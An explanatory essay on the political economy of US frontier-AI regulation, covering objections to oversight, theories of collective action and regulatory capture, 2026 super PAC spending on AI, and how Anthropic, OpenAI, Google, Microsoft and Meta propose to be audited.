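Delaying useful AI systems also does harm. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has cut the cost of early drug discovery by 30 to 70%. In the article, an official at the Abundance Institute argues that AlphaFold exists because researchers could release imperfect models and improve them in the open. If a law delayed a system like that by a year, some patients would get a treatment a year later, and few of them would know why. But AlphaFold took far less training compute than the 10^26 operations specified in most frontier bills, so the example is a stronger argument against broad rules than against rules for the few largest models.

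Dean Ball, a policy writer who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, points out that a developer earns back a significant part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that every week of delay shortens that window. It does if regulators hold up one company while its rivals continue, but if they hold up every company for the same four weeks, the window mostly shifts later instead of shrinking. An unpredictable queue may therefore harm developers more than a fixed waiting period.

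Sacks's main complaint is that models would have to line up for approval while China catches up. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He also expects large companies to end up steering the regulator. Stanford HAI shares part of this concern, since a licensing scheme could burden organisations with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and concentrate the market. A high threshold would spare small companies at first, but they would face the full process as soon as they tried to compete at the frontier.

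Openly released models are especially difficult to regulate because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. A law that requires developers to be able to shut a model down could therefore ban open release without mentioning it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned against rushing to regulate, arguing that people will not understand advanced AI until they have built it. This is a good reason to distrust detailed rules written in advance, but a weaker objection to testing finished models. Testing before release is also more valuable when a model cannot be recalled afterwards.

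### A regulator that bends to pressure

Ball made a different objection in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. He worries about what a regulator would become. He does not dismiss the risks of AI, and has since told Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research is a real threat.

Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* starts from two premises that are hard to deny. The first is that over ten or twenty years, AI will threaten the livelihoods of politically influential groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. The second is that such groups can pressure regulators, directly or through politicians.

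His conclusion rests on two further claims. The first is that the most capable general models will probably do the work in all these fields, so an agency that controls the models has power over every use of them. The second is that if catastrophes are rare, the agency's staff will have little to do but will still have a budget to defend.

Ball imagines parents starting to teach their children with AI, which threatens jobs in public schools. The teachers' unions turn to the legislature, which turns to the one agency with expertise in these models. The agency has no authority over education, but it has the developer's safety documents, and the law contains vague phrases such as "reasonable margin of safety". It can find fault, demand records or sue, and the legislature may reward it with more staff and wider powers. The version of SB 1047 that Ball was discussing would also have let the agency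 freely change the compute threshold for models adapted from larger ones, and so regulate many more of them.

The two opening premises apply to almost any regulator, and most people do not want to abolish aviation safety regulation just because airlines and unions lobby. The argument depends on how broad the models are and how much discretion the agency has. A teachers' union would gain little from lobbying an agency that can only test for a short list of dangers against published standards. Ball seems to accept this. His later proposal for private oversight bodies, discussed in *Liability for misuse of models*, would let the government certify those bodies and revoke their licences but would not give it broad power to make rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models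 or uses.

A reader of the 2024 essay raised another problem. If no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will write a new law in a panic, and it may well be broader and worse. Something like this happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on national-security grounds. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, as Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) recounts.

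Ball thought the order came from real security concerns, but also from inexperience and politics (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). The order supports his view that officials will use power over models erratically. It also shows that they can do so without a frontier-AI regulator, so refusing to create one offers little protection against erratic use of that power.

In November, Sacks predicted a more sinister version, in which officials withhold approval until a developer suppresses whatever they consider disinformation. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act is much narrower because it covers only imminent catastrophes. But Sacks is predicting how officials would stretch such powers later, and no one can refute that prediction by pointing to the text of a bill. Clear limits and quick appeals to a court would reduce the danger, but people who distrust the government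 will still want more.

### Interests that depend on ideas

The economist Dani Rodrik argues that an opponent's beliefs and interests are not separate things. Rodrik (2014) begins *When Ideas Trump Interests* by observing that hardly anyone in politics asks for a policy on the grounds that it benefits them. They appeal to the public interest instead. Such appeals presumably persuade some people, since nobody would bother making them if everyone knew they were only a cover for self-interest.

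More fundamentally, he argues that people cannot work out their own interests without ideas. A chief executive has to decide what to pursue, whether that is profit, reputation or a place in history. The executive also needs a theory of how the world works. For example, testing protects a company's profits if customers will desert AI after a disaster, but otherwise it is only a cost. Finally, the executive has to know which options exist. Economists often treat all this as settled and explain the policy by the interest, even though the ideas explain much of it.

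New policy ideas can also resolve a conflict. In the late 1970s, China's government depended on cheap grain that farmers had to deliver at fixed prices. Freeing the market would have reduced state revenue and deprived city workers of their rations. Officials kept the compulsory deliveries but let farmers sell anything extra at market prices, so output could rise without taking much from those who benefited from the old system. Ball's proposal would similarly compensate companies for accepting a private overseer by protecting them from some lawsuits, which would not require raising $60 billion in tax. Whether the public would benefit depends on how strict the overseers are.

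Rodrik's argument makes it harder to sort opponents into the sincere and the self-interested, and so does income. A person whose salary depends on fast AI development will hear more arguments for it, and may find them more convincing, without lying. Employers also tend to hire people who already agree with them, so jobs and opinions would be linked even if nobody changed their mind. The same applies to supporters, since professional auditors would gain from compulsory audits and safety researchers gain standing when people take the risks seriously.

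### Telling belief from interest

A position based on belief should not change when an opponent's incentives change but the evidence does not. Trump changed his position on September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" post, when he signed the voluntary accord endorsing outside auditors. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, connects the change to the coming elections and cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails. The public evidence about AI had changed little in those two weeks, but Trump had dined privately with Amodei two days before signing and may have heard something persuasive. The accord also had no legal force, so signing it did not require him to give up his view of the takeover risk.

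Sacks has been more consistent. In May 2025 he said that people were exaggerating legitimate concerns, and he said much the same after leaving his White House post. This is only weak evidence of sincerity, because his financial interests may not have changed when his job did. CBS News lists SpaceX, which now develops frontier models, among the companies he has invested in. Ball's incentives changed more sharply when he moved to OpenAI in June 2026. When he announced the move, he still favoured state transparency laws and independent verification. But OpenAI presumably knew his views when it hired him, so cases where his published advice and the company's interests diverge will be more informative.

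Opposition based on beliefs can change with new evidence even when payoffs stay the same. The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling earlier safety policies, then began to consider vetting models in May 2026. Lawfare attributes the shift to Mythos, a model that can break into computer systems. Officials seem to have learned from evidence, but such a model also changes what the government stands to gain from early access. Sacks responded to the Hugging Face break-in by advising developers to trade some power for reliability, but he still opposed a regulator.

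Sacks's response is consistent with his beliefs, though it may look stubborn, because the break-in is evidence about the risk and he objects mainly to the form of regulation and its side effects. Evidence about waiting times would test his view more fairly. He warns of approvals that take years, whereas the June order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. If reviews stay short and he still predicts long queues, that would suggest his view rests on something other than evidence. Even then, people with different starting beliefs can draw opposite lessons from the same event. One may see the break-in as proof that developers need supervision, while another may notice that it began during a safety test.

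Many people with nothing to gain also object to at least some kinds of mandatory oversight. Guha and colleagues, Koonin and Dickinson all have serious objections, and none has an obvious financial stake in defeating a licensing law. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast host who takes the risk of extinction seriously says he dislikes the idea of an AI regulator modelled on the drug agency, though he might accept one if there were nothing better. But roughly three in four Californians in a spring survey wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. Most of them have no stake in an AI company either, though people answering survey questions about testing are rarely told about queues or captured regulators.

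Opposition to mandatory oversight therefore cannot be only a cover for profit. But sincerity does not explain why legislators listen to some sincere people and not others. A company that would lose from a rule can pay to spread objections that other people sincerely hold, so it has little need to invent its own.

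## Concentrated costs, dispersed benefits and political spending

The testing law in the earlier example would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million households and would cost the leading developer $30 billion and a second developer $25 billion. Suppose a letter to Congress has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome. The letter is then worth a tenth of a cent to the household that writes it, which is less than the price of a stamp. If the leading developer can shift the odds by one percentage point, doing so is worth $300 million to it. It therefore makes sense for the developer to hire lobbyists and buy advertising and for the household to do nothing, even though households together have almost twice as much at stake as the two developers.

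### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when everyone in a group will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped to get it, each member would rather leave the cost to the others. One member will pay the whole cost only if that member's own share of the benefit is larger. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". He called a large group "latent" if nobody's contribution makes a noticeable difference, and such a group usually stays unorganised however much its members would gain in total.

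Suppose a $50 million campaign could raise or lower the testing law's chance of passing by one percentage point. A campaign for the law would be worth $1 billion to households as a group but only $10 to each, so no household would fund it. A campaign against the law would be worth $300 million to the leading developer, which would be willing to pay for it alone. The follower would then gain $250 million without contributing. Industries have free riders too, and Olson expected the largest members to pay most of the cost.

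Some large groups organise anyway. Olson argued that they attract members with benefits that only members get, such as insurance or help in a dispute with an employer, and use the dues to pay for political activity. A trade union can therefore campaign on AI policy without recruiting anyone for that purpose.

### How politicians weigh the two sides

George Stigler, who named the Coase theorem, applied similar reasoning to regulators in a 1971 article. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both in return for favourable rules, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors. Most voters never learn what those rules cost them. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation they want. Taken literally, his conclusion implies that laws industries dislike should be rare.

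In 1976 Sam Peltzman, also an economist, produced a version that does leave room. His regulator sets the price p in an industry and wants as much political support, M, as possible. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and it increases with the industry's profit π, which itself depends on the price: π = f(p). The regulator raises the price until

−M_p = M_π × f′(p)

The left side is the consumer support lost by raising the price slightly. The right side is the industry support gained, which is the extra profit, f′(p), times the support each dollar of profit brings, M_π. At the monopoly price, f′(p) is zero, so raising the price further would gain no industry support but would still lose consumer support. The regulator therefore sets the price below the monopoly level, though usually above the competitive one.

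The same trade-off applies to the strictness of a testing law. Suppose strictness s runs from 0 to 1, households gain $100 billion × s, and developers lose $55 billion × s², which gives the original figures at s = 1. A politician who weights a dollar of developers' losses k times as heavily as a dollar of households' gains will choose s = 0.91/k. With equal weights, the law is nearly as strict as possible and the net gain is about $45 billion. With k = 5, strictness falls to 0.18 and the net gain falls to $16 billion.

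In Peltzman's theory, an influential industry usually ends up with a weak law rather than none. The state laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, but not to wait for approval, roughly fit that prediction. But legislators who sincerely wanted a cautious start would have written much the same laws.

Gary Becker (1983) treated politics as a contest between pressure groups. In his model, the outcome depends on how effective each group is compared with its opponents, including how well it controls its own free riders. The model also gives some reason for optimism about efficient reforms, because the side that would lose more from a bad outcome has more reason to fight. If households and developers were equally good at turning each dollar at stake into pressure, households would win, because they have $100 billion at stake and developers have $55 billion. To win, developers would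 need to be at least 1.8 times as effective per dollar. Olson's argument suggests that they could easily be, unless somebody solves the households' free-rider problem for them.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

In the 2026 congressional elections, two networks of super PACs campaigned on opposite sides of AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

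Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light federal rules that would override state laws. It has raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of election filings. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These donations make up 93% of the total. The next-largest named donor, the investor Ron Conway, gave $500,000. Many other companies and investors would benefit from lighter rules, so this looks very much like Olson's privileged group, in which a few large members pay and the rest benefit without contributing.

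Public First wants stricter oversight. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, since Anthropic's money can pay for other work and free other donations for campaigning. The full list of donors is not public, because American nonprofits of this kind don't have to disclose them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the network for this, but notes that Leading the Future also has an undisclosed nonprofit arm.

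The side with 100 million scattered beneficiaries therefore raised about as much as the side with a few members who stood to lose heavily. This contradicts Olson's simple prediction, but his theory allows for it, because a collective good needs only one contributor who values it at more than it costs. Anthropic is an unusual advocate for the general public, since it would have to obey the rules itself and may have commercial reasons to want them. If the public depends on such a donor, it gets the version of oversight the donor prefers, and only for as long as the donor keeps paying.

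Not all the money for oversight came from one company. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, lists Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, as a backer of an allied committee. A separate group, Guardrails Alliance, drew support from AI workers and from two organisations of teachers and professors, which had members and collected dues long before the debate over AI began.

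### Why the totals differ

Published figures for Leading the Future range from $27 million to $140 million, mostly because they measure different things. The $27 million figure, from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, covers only primaries. The $140 million figure is what the network itself announced it had raised, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit's post-election account describes that money as committed, so the total probably includes pledges. Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

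| Leading the Future | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Money raised or promised, by its own account | Axios |
| $80.8 million | Money its committees reported receiving | Citation Needed |
| At least $54 million | Spending, probably including overheads and state races | NDTV Profit |
| $37.3 million | Spending for or against candidates for Congress | Citation Needed |
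| $27.4 million | The same, in primaries only | UA.News |

The bottom two rows are consistent. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the network's general-election spending at about $10 million, and adding that to $27.4 million gives almost exactly $37.3 million. Adding up the committees' separate accounts risks counting the same dollars twice, because the committees transfer money to one another. In the second quarter of 2026, for instance, the main committee passed $10 million to each of its two party affiliates (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

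Public First says it spent more than $63 million, which is hard to reconcile with the election filings. All the committees favouring oversight, including several outside its network, had reported a total of $44.4 million by November 6. Public First's figure may include issue advertising that does not count as campaigning for a candidate. Late filings also change the totals. Leading the Future's support for one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina, rose from $3.2 million in the filings that Gage used to $5.2 million by November 22.

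The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of the spending for him vary more. HR News (2026) gives $13.2 million from Public First, based on filings, while NDTV Profit and Stan give about $15 million. Fortune (2026) reports $19 million, but that includes spending by other committees that favour AI safety.

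### How the candidates did

Bores lost, by roughly 39% to 35%, although his supporters had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The result is difficult to attribute to either network. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. He had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and a committee backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reported that Bores gained support after the attacks began, so they may have helped him even though he lost.

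| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | About $8 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million or more for Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint lost |
| Utah 1st | $1.1 million for Ben McAdams | – | McAdams won |
| California 11th | – | $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
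| North Carolina, Democratic primary | – | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |

Leading the Future, which opposes strict oversight, backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won seats when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%). These win rates mostly reflect which races each network entered. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning will finish with about 39 winners even if its money has no effect.

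White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how misleading a super PAC's win rate can be. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. When White separated the races by how close they were, Fairshake's side had won all 74 where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

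According to Gage, Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general-election races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and all three lost. The South Carolina loss is the most striking because Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. But three races are a small sample, all three candidates were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Public First's results also split by party, as its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and another group hostile to the industry, Tomorrow Together, targeted ten candidates between them in the general election. Gage reports that all ten lost, but most of them were Republicans too. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer, gave super PACs $486 million, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed most heavily won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super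 PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). A better test of the spending's effect would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the money arrived, or with the results of similar candidates who received none.

Spending in safe seats can still make sense for a donor who wants a sympathetic hearing later. It has little to do with persuading voters about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another advertisement promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". But candidates who receive such support do not reliably side with their donors. McAdams now calls for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom the network supported with over $2 million in his successful run for governor of Florida,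 backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

The money may also have frightened legislators who never became targets. Election results don't show when a legislator quietly drops an audit requirement to avoid an $8 million campaign, and this is probably the biggest gap in the evidence about political spending on AI. The threat was presumably more convincing in June, after Bores lost, than after November.

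### When an issue becomes prominent

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, suggests why the money achieved so little in November. It compares rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers there usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, as long as few voters were paying attention. Politicians deferred to the managers' expertise, and journalists had little reason to question it. Managers had a harder time on executive pay, which made people angry. Culpepper concludes that business loses influence as an issue becomes more prominent, because politicians then expect to win votes by opposing business. The equivalent in Peltzman's account is consumers starting to notice the price.

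AI was a prominent issue by the autumn. Fifty-six per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote, and two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. The first figure probably overstates how many votes AI changed, because people tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and this question combined AI with data centres. HR News noted shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

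Local ballots are harder to dismiss because they had consequences. By Gage's count, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across 10 states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. NDTV Profit's tally differs slightly, with 43 cities voting for restrictions, but is also lopsided. Opponents had also been winning without ballots. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

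These votes are weaker evidence of support for mandatory oversight than they first appear. The people near a proposed data centre are a small group with a lot to lose, and they can meet easily, so Olson's theory predicts that they will organise. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mainly over the environment and quality of life. A testing law would protect everyone a little from a disaster that may never happen, so no similar local group has as much reason to organise for it. Someone who voted against a data centre may also have no opinion about audits.

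Still, donors and committees behaved as if public attention was hurting them. The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Brockman cancelled his second gift after OpenAI staff protested, and Conway said he would not donate again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future explained its caution differently, saying that money goes further in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the network finished with more than $20 million unspent.

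The spending seems to have drawn some of this attention. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the industry's groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters, and Bores said the same after his defeat. If Culpepper is right, a large public campaign is a risky way for an industry to fight regulation, because it can draw voters' attention to an issue on which the industry had an advantage while few of them were following it. Lobbying over the wording of a bill is much less likely to attract that attention.

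Even when AI is a prominent issue, voters may force a legislature to pass a law about it and then pay no attention to whether the law includes independent audits, as may have happened with New York's RAISE Act. Culpepper's theory suggests that industry would have the least influence over whether a law passes and the most over its definitions, thresholds and deadlines.

### Influence through information

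Companies also influence rules by shaping what officials know. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about regulatory capture. They define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying that improves a rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence. The definition is sensible but hard to apply. Whether industry captured New York's law, for instance, depends on whether audits are worth having, which the two sides dispute.

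The researchers list 15 channels of influence, and four came up most often in the interviews.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems officials discuss and which standards and measurements they treat as normal |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence what researchers study and whose work gets attention |
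| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what to release, withhold or emphasise |

Campaign donations are among the 15 channels but not among these four. The interviews took place before either AI network existed, so experts might rank donations higher now. The counts show how many experts raised a channel, not how much it changes policy, and because none of the experts came from industry, they may have been quicker to see undue influence. They worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, whereas Stigler's original theory emphasised the opposite danger, strict rules that keep new competitors out.

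If companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, some of that material should appear in the public comments that federal agencies request when they consider new rules. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. They used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

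Businesses cited less than almost every other type of commenter. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. The researchers expected companies to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Thirty-eight commenters, 10 of them businesses, made 55% of all self-citations.

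This is decent evidence against one version of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with studies, but much weaker evidence about influence in general. Many of the proposals never became rules, so the researchers could not measure whether the comments changed anything. They cite earlier work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields. A well-connected company may also not need to cite sources. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the formal argument to them and make their own case in private meetings.

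Nobody else can cite a developer's most valuable information, such as the results of internal tests on an unreleased model. Officials deciding whether to make testing compulsory have to rely largely on what developers choose to show them. A testing law would give officials their own evidence, but only after they had decided whether to support the law.

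## Why AI companies take different sides

Real AI developers disagree about which laws to support, unlike the two in the testing-law example, which both lose billions and so both have a reason to fight the law. In September 2026, Anthropic supported a Massachusetts proposal for outside risk assessments every four months, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. That spring, OpenAI had supported an Illinois liability bill that Anthropic opposed. Economists have described several ways a rule can cost an industry money overall but leave some of its companies better off.

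### How a company can gain from a rule that binds it

The simplest way is for the rule to hurt competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs, provided it raises other companies' costs by enough. Rivals with higher costs charge more or sell less, which lets the company charge more too. At its current level of sales, it gains if

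rise in the market price > rise in its own cost per unit

Suppose a testing rule adds $1 a month to a leading developer's cost of serving each customer and $4 to a small rival's, and the market price rises by $2. The leader earns $1 more per customer and the rival earns $2 less. A fixed annual cost, by contrast, doesn't change what it costs to serve one more customer, so the leader benefits only if it drives a rival out or stops a new one from entering.

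In 1975, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock sought to explain why polluting industries preferred limits on quantity to taxes. They described a case in which regulation doesn't have to hurt any existing company. Suppose ten factories each make 10 units at a cost of $10 per unit and sell them for $10 each. A limit of 8 units per factory makes the product scarce and raises the price to $12, so each factory earns a profit of $16, or $160 in total. They keep this profit only as long as nobody can build another factory. A tax of $2 per unit could have the same effect on output and price, but the government would collect the $160.

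A cap on training compute, or an agreed slowdown, could raise profits for AI developers that already have permits, because they could sell each model for longer and spend less on chips to keep up with each other. If this theory is right, they should favour caps and oppose a compute tax that would slow them just as much. But foreign developers outside the cap could still compete with them, so a US-only limit would be much less profitable for them than a worldwide one.

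Bruce Yandle's 1983 theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" describes alliances between groups with different motives. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the legal shops were closed. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. The ban's form also suited the bootleggers, because it stopped legal sales but not drinking.

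Regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define by its harm to the public, is about who controls the rule. A company can support a rule to hurt a rival and then have no influence over the regulator, and an industry can capture a regulator whose creation it opposed.

If large developers support mandatory yearly audits because small developers cannot afford them, they are raising rivals' costs. Buchanan and Tullock's theory barely applies, because an audit does not limit how much anyone sells. It would be capture if the auditors ended up using a lenient standard that developers wrote for themselves. Yandle's theory predicts that safety groups and large developers will be on the same side, and they are. Saxena quotes Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, as saying that both already support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. But a good rule might attract the same supporters,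 so the alliance alone does little to confirm the theory.

### Fixed costs and size tiers

A fixed compliance cost of $50 million is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and 25% for one with $200 million. If both have 20% profit margins before this cost, it equals 1.25% of the large company's $4 billion profit and exceeds the small company's entire $40 million profit.

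Legislators can reduce this difference by giving larger companies more duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers in the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the previous 36 months, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, must also retain an independent verification organisation, which continuously assesses its safety measures and can see unredacted records at any time. The June draft would have required large developers to undergo audits twice a year, according to IAPP, an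 association of privacy professionals.

Suppose the $50 million consists of $2 million for the reports, $18 million for the framework and audit, and $30 million for the continuous assessment. These figures are invented to illustrate what the tiers do.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | Tier | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | $30 billion | Very large | $50 million | 0.25% |
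| Well-funded challenger | $200 million | $1.5 billion | Large | $20 million | 10% |
| Lean challenger | $200 million | $300 million | Basic | $2 million | 1% |

The tiers cut the lean challenger's burden from 25% of revenue to 1%. They help the well-funded challenger less, and its burden as a share of revenue is still 40 times the giant's. Revenue exaggerates the problem, though, for a company that relies on investors' money. As a share of yearly AI spending, the cost is 4% for this challenger and 0.5% for the giant.

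The tiers do not apply to the maximum fine for breaking the reporting and audit rules, which is $1 million per violation per day. That is almost two days' revenue for either challenger and about 26 minutes' revenue for the giant. A court could impose less, but a cautious small company has to plan for the maximum. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes penalties that increase with a company's global revenue, which would fix this disparity. It would also exempt both challengers from all its duties, because it covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

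### What smaller companies object to

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can answer small companies that complain about cost by pointing to its spending thresholds. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, they said the thresholds let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". This is a good answer for a company far below the thresholds. The July text would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by rule, but not lower them.

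Besides cost, competitors have objected to the largest developers' influence over the rules. When those developers published their proposals for regulation, Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, asked who gets to define the rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) lists its response among the criticisms from competitors. An exemption for smaller companies doesn't settle that question. If the largest developers help write the testing standards, the standards will probably suit the way they work, and a smaller company will have to meet them once it grows. Its customers may also ask for the same certificates long before any law requires them.

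Google's proposal makes this worry fairly concrete. It would create an industry-funded regulator with industry representatives on its board. Companies would become members once they had developed a frontier model, and those that hadn't would have no seat while members wrote the rules for joining. Independent directors and a supervising federal agency could protect outsiders, but only if they knew enough to notice when a technical standard was unfair.

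### What five companies ask for

The largest companies disagree most about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. The table draws on Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), all published in June. For Microsoft and Meta, it relies mainly on the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues. Microsoft's position dates from 2023.

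| Company | Who may block a release | Who checks | How often | Who controls the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Independent evaluators | "Regularly", alongside company risk reports every six months | Government may license, rate and randomly assign evaluators |
| OpenAI | Nobody outside the company | Government testers, plus an outside auditor | Tests before major releases; yearly audits | Developer hires the auditor; government sets standards for technical assessors |
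| Google | No discretionary government veto; the company attests that it followed its framework | Established audit firms | Yearly | An industry-funded regulator under a federal agency |
| Microsoft | A licensing agency | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Meta | Its own independent board | Each release | Not addressed |

OpenAI would make government tests compulsory, but a developer could release its model without penalty if the testers missed their deadline. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by underfunding the testers. Anthropic recommends outside evaluation outright but presents a set of options for the power to block a model. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk alone and would need a specific violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

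The audits Google proposes would initially check only whether a company had followed its own published framework. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to their findings before the report became final, and the report would then go confidentially to the regulator. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would publish their reviews and could criticise the developer in public. It is unclear whether Google wants its audits to be compulsory, since Walker (2026) calls them "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's own summary of the proposal.

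### Interest, habit and conviction

A company may support a rule because the rule helps it against competitors, because it already does what the rule requires, or because its leaders think the rule is right. These reasons are hard to separate, because leaders who worry about a danger tend to adopt precautions early, and a rule requiring those precautions is then easy for their company to follow.

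Anthropic, for example, adopted its voluntary safety policy in September 2023, two years before California's law. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes risk reports and external review. Anthropic said that much of its plan for complying with California's law came from practices it had followed for years, so its existing practices predict its proposals very well. A law based on those practices would also cost Anthropic less than a rival starting from nothing, as Salop and Scheffman would point out. But the size thresholds make small companies an unlikely target, and the rivals who would pay are OpenAI, Google and Meta.

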